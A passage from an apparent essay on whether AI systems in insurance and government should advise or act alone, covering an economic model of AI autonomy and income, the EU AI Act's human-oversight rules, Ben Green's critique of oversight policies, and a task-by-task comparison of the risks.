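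Many small decisions can amount to a policy, which is a problem for Drexler's distinction. If software settles 8,000 claims a day, the standard it applies for reasonable evidence becomes the insurer's standard, whatever strategy the board approved. Gwern also describes how the American air force struggled to find enough drone pilots, and signs that operational pressure was leading those it had to rubber-stamp decisions. Senior people will probably keep their authority, as Drexler predicts, but the people lower down who approve individual cases are in a weaker position.

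### More output, and who receives it

The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs examined what would be lost by keeping AI as an assistant. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) adds AI to the arrangement behind Garicano's span formula, in which workers refer hard problems to more knowledgeable people. In their model, anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve all the easier ones, every AI system has the same knowledge, and there is far more computing power than human time. They compare AI that can take on problems alone with AI that can only help people with problems they already have.

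To see how the results arise, suppose that everyone attempts one problem a day and each solved problem is worth 1. Beginners can solve 20 per cent of problems, the AI 80 per cent and experts 90 per cent. Helping with a problem takes a quarter of a day, and nobody can refer a problem more than once. There are more experts than the beginners need.

| Average daily income | Without AI | AI can only assist | AI can also work alone |
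|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.00 |

Without AI, some experts work alone and earn 0.90, so a day of an expert's time costs 0.90. A beginner needs a fifth of a day of help, so they pay 0.18 and keep 0.72. If AI can only assist, most computing power sits idle, so competition drives its price to zero and beginners keep the full 0.80. If AI can work alone, computing power can earn 0.80 a day without a beginner, so a beginner has to pay 0.16 for a fifth of a day of its help. An expert can then supervise 20 AI workers and raise the number of problems those workers solve from 16 to 18.

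Ide and Talamàs find the same pattern in their full model, which includes people at every level of knowledge. AI that can work alone produces more in total but mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only assist most benefits the least knowledgeable. A government that restricted autonomy would therefore give up some output for a more equal distribution of income. It could in principle allow autonomous AI and share the gains through taxes, though nothing in the model guarantees that it would.

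The model leaves out much of what makes autonomy risky. Like Garicano's formula, it assumes that no errors go undetected. It also assumes that beginners spend no time reading or checking the AI's advice, and that nobody loses skills by relying on it. Including undetected errors would reduce the output advantage of AI that works alone, perhaps by a lot in some fields, while including the time spent reading advice would reduce the benefit of AI that only assists.

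### When the law requires a person

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that score people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

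These duties do not apply yet because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that form part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys.

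Article 14 doesn't require every high-risk system to remain a tool. A provider may be able to comply by having a person monitor the system who can stop it but doesn't approve each decision. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

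The public-policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for. Experiments on AI advice partly support him, since people often accept wrong recommendations and override right ones. Green's more serious charge is that requiring oversight makes matters worse, because it lets a government adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, and then blame that person when they don't.

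Article 14 partly addresses this objection. It mentions automation bias, and the Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But an official who has the training and authority, and knows about automation bias, can still miss most of the errors. Much will depend on whether regulators interpret "effectively" as requiring evidence that overseers catch mistakes.

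Green would require that evidence before an agency adopts a system. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both claims to public review. This would be slow and expensive for minor uses. For decisions about benefits, bail or asylum, the delay and expense are reasonable because the people affected usually can't choose a different agency.

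### Choosing by task

An insurer can keep an AI system as a tool in some parts of its business and let it act in others. The table compares what the insurer would give up by keeping the system as a tool with what it would risk by letting the system act.

| Task | Given up if the system only advises | Risked if it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking suspicious card payments | Most of the benefit, since the money leaves within seconds | Honest customers stranded without a working card |
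| Paying small windscreen claims | Several minutes of an officer's time per claim | Many small errors, or fraud by people who learn the system's habits |
| Refusing a disability claim | The officer's time, and some consistency between cases | Serious harm to someone who may be unable to appeal |
| Setting the policy on doubtful evidence | A few days every year or so | The same mistake in thousands of cases |

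The first two tasks suit a system that acts within firm limits, such as a maximum loss per day. Limits matter most when nobody has time to step in. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. The last two tasks suit a tool, provided that the officer has enough time to judge each disability claim herself. If she has only 30 seconds per claim, the insurer takes on most of the risk of using an agent while still paying her salary.

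Some arrangements fall between a tool and a fully autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues mention limiting what a system knows, what it can do or how far ahead it can plan. An insurer could let software gather documents and arrange repairs by itself while a person decides whether to refuse a claim. It could also let the software approve claims but never refuse them, so that its mistakes cost the insurer money rather than deprive a claimant of help.

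Whatever the insurer decides, it has to enforce the choice outside the model. A claims tool stays a tool only if it has no password for the payment system and nobody writes the few lines of code that would carry out its recommendations. If the insurer later wants to relax that rule, it could sensibly follow Karnofsky's suggestion for data collection and remove the human check from one step at a time, only after that step has repeatedly worked as intended.
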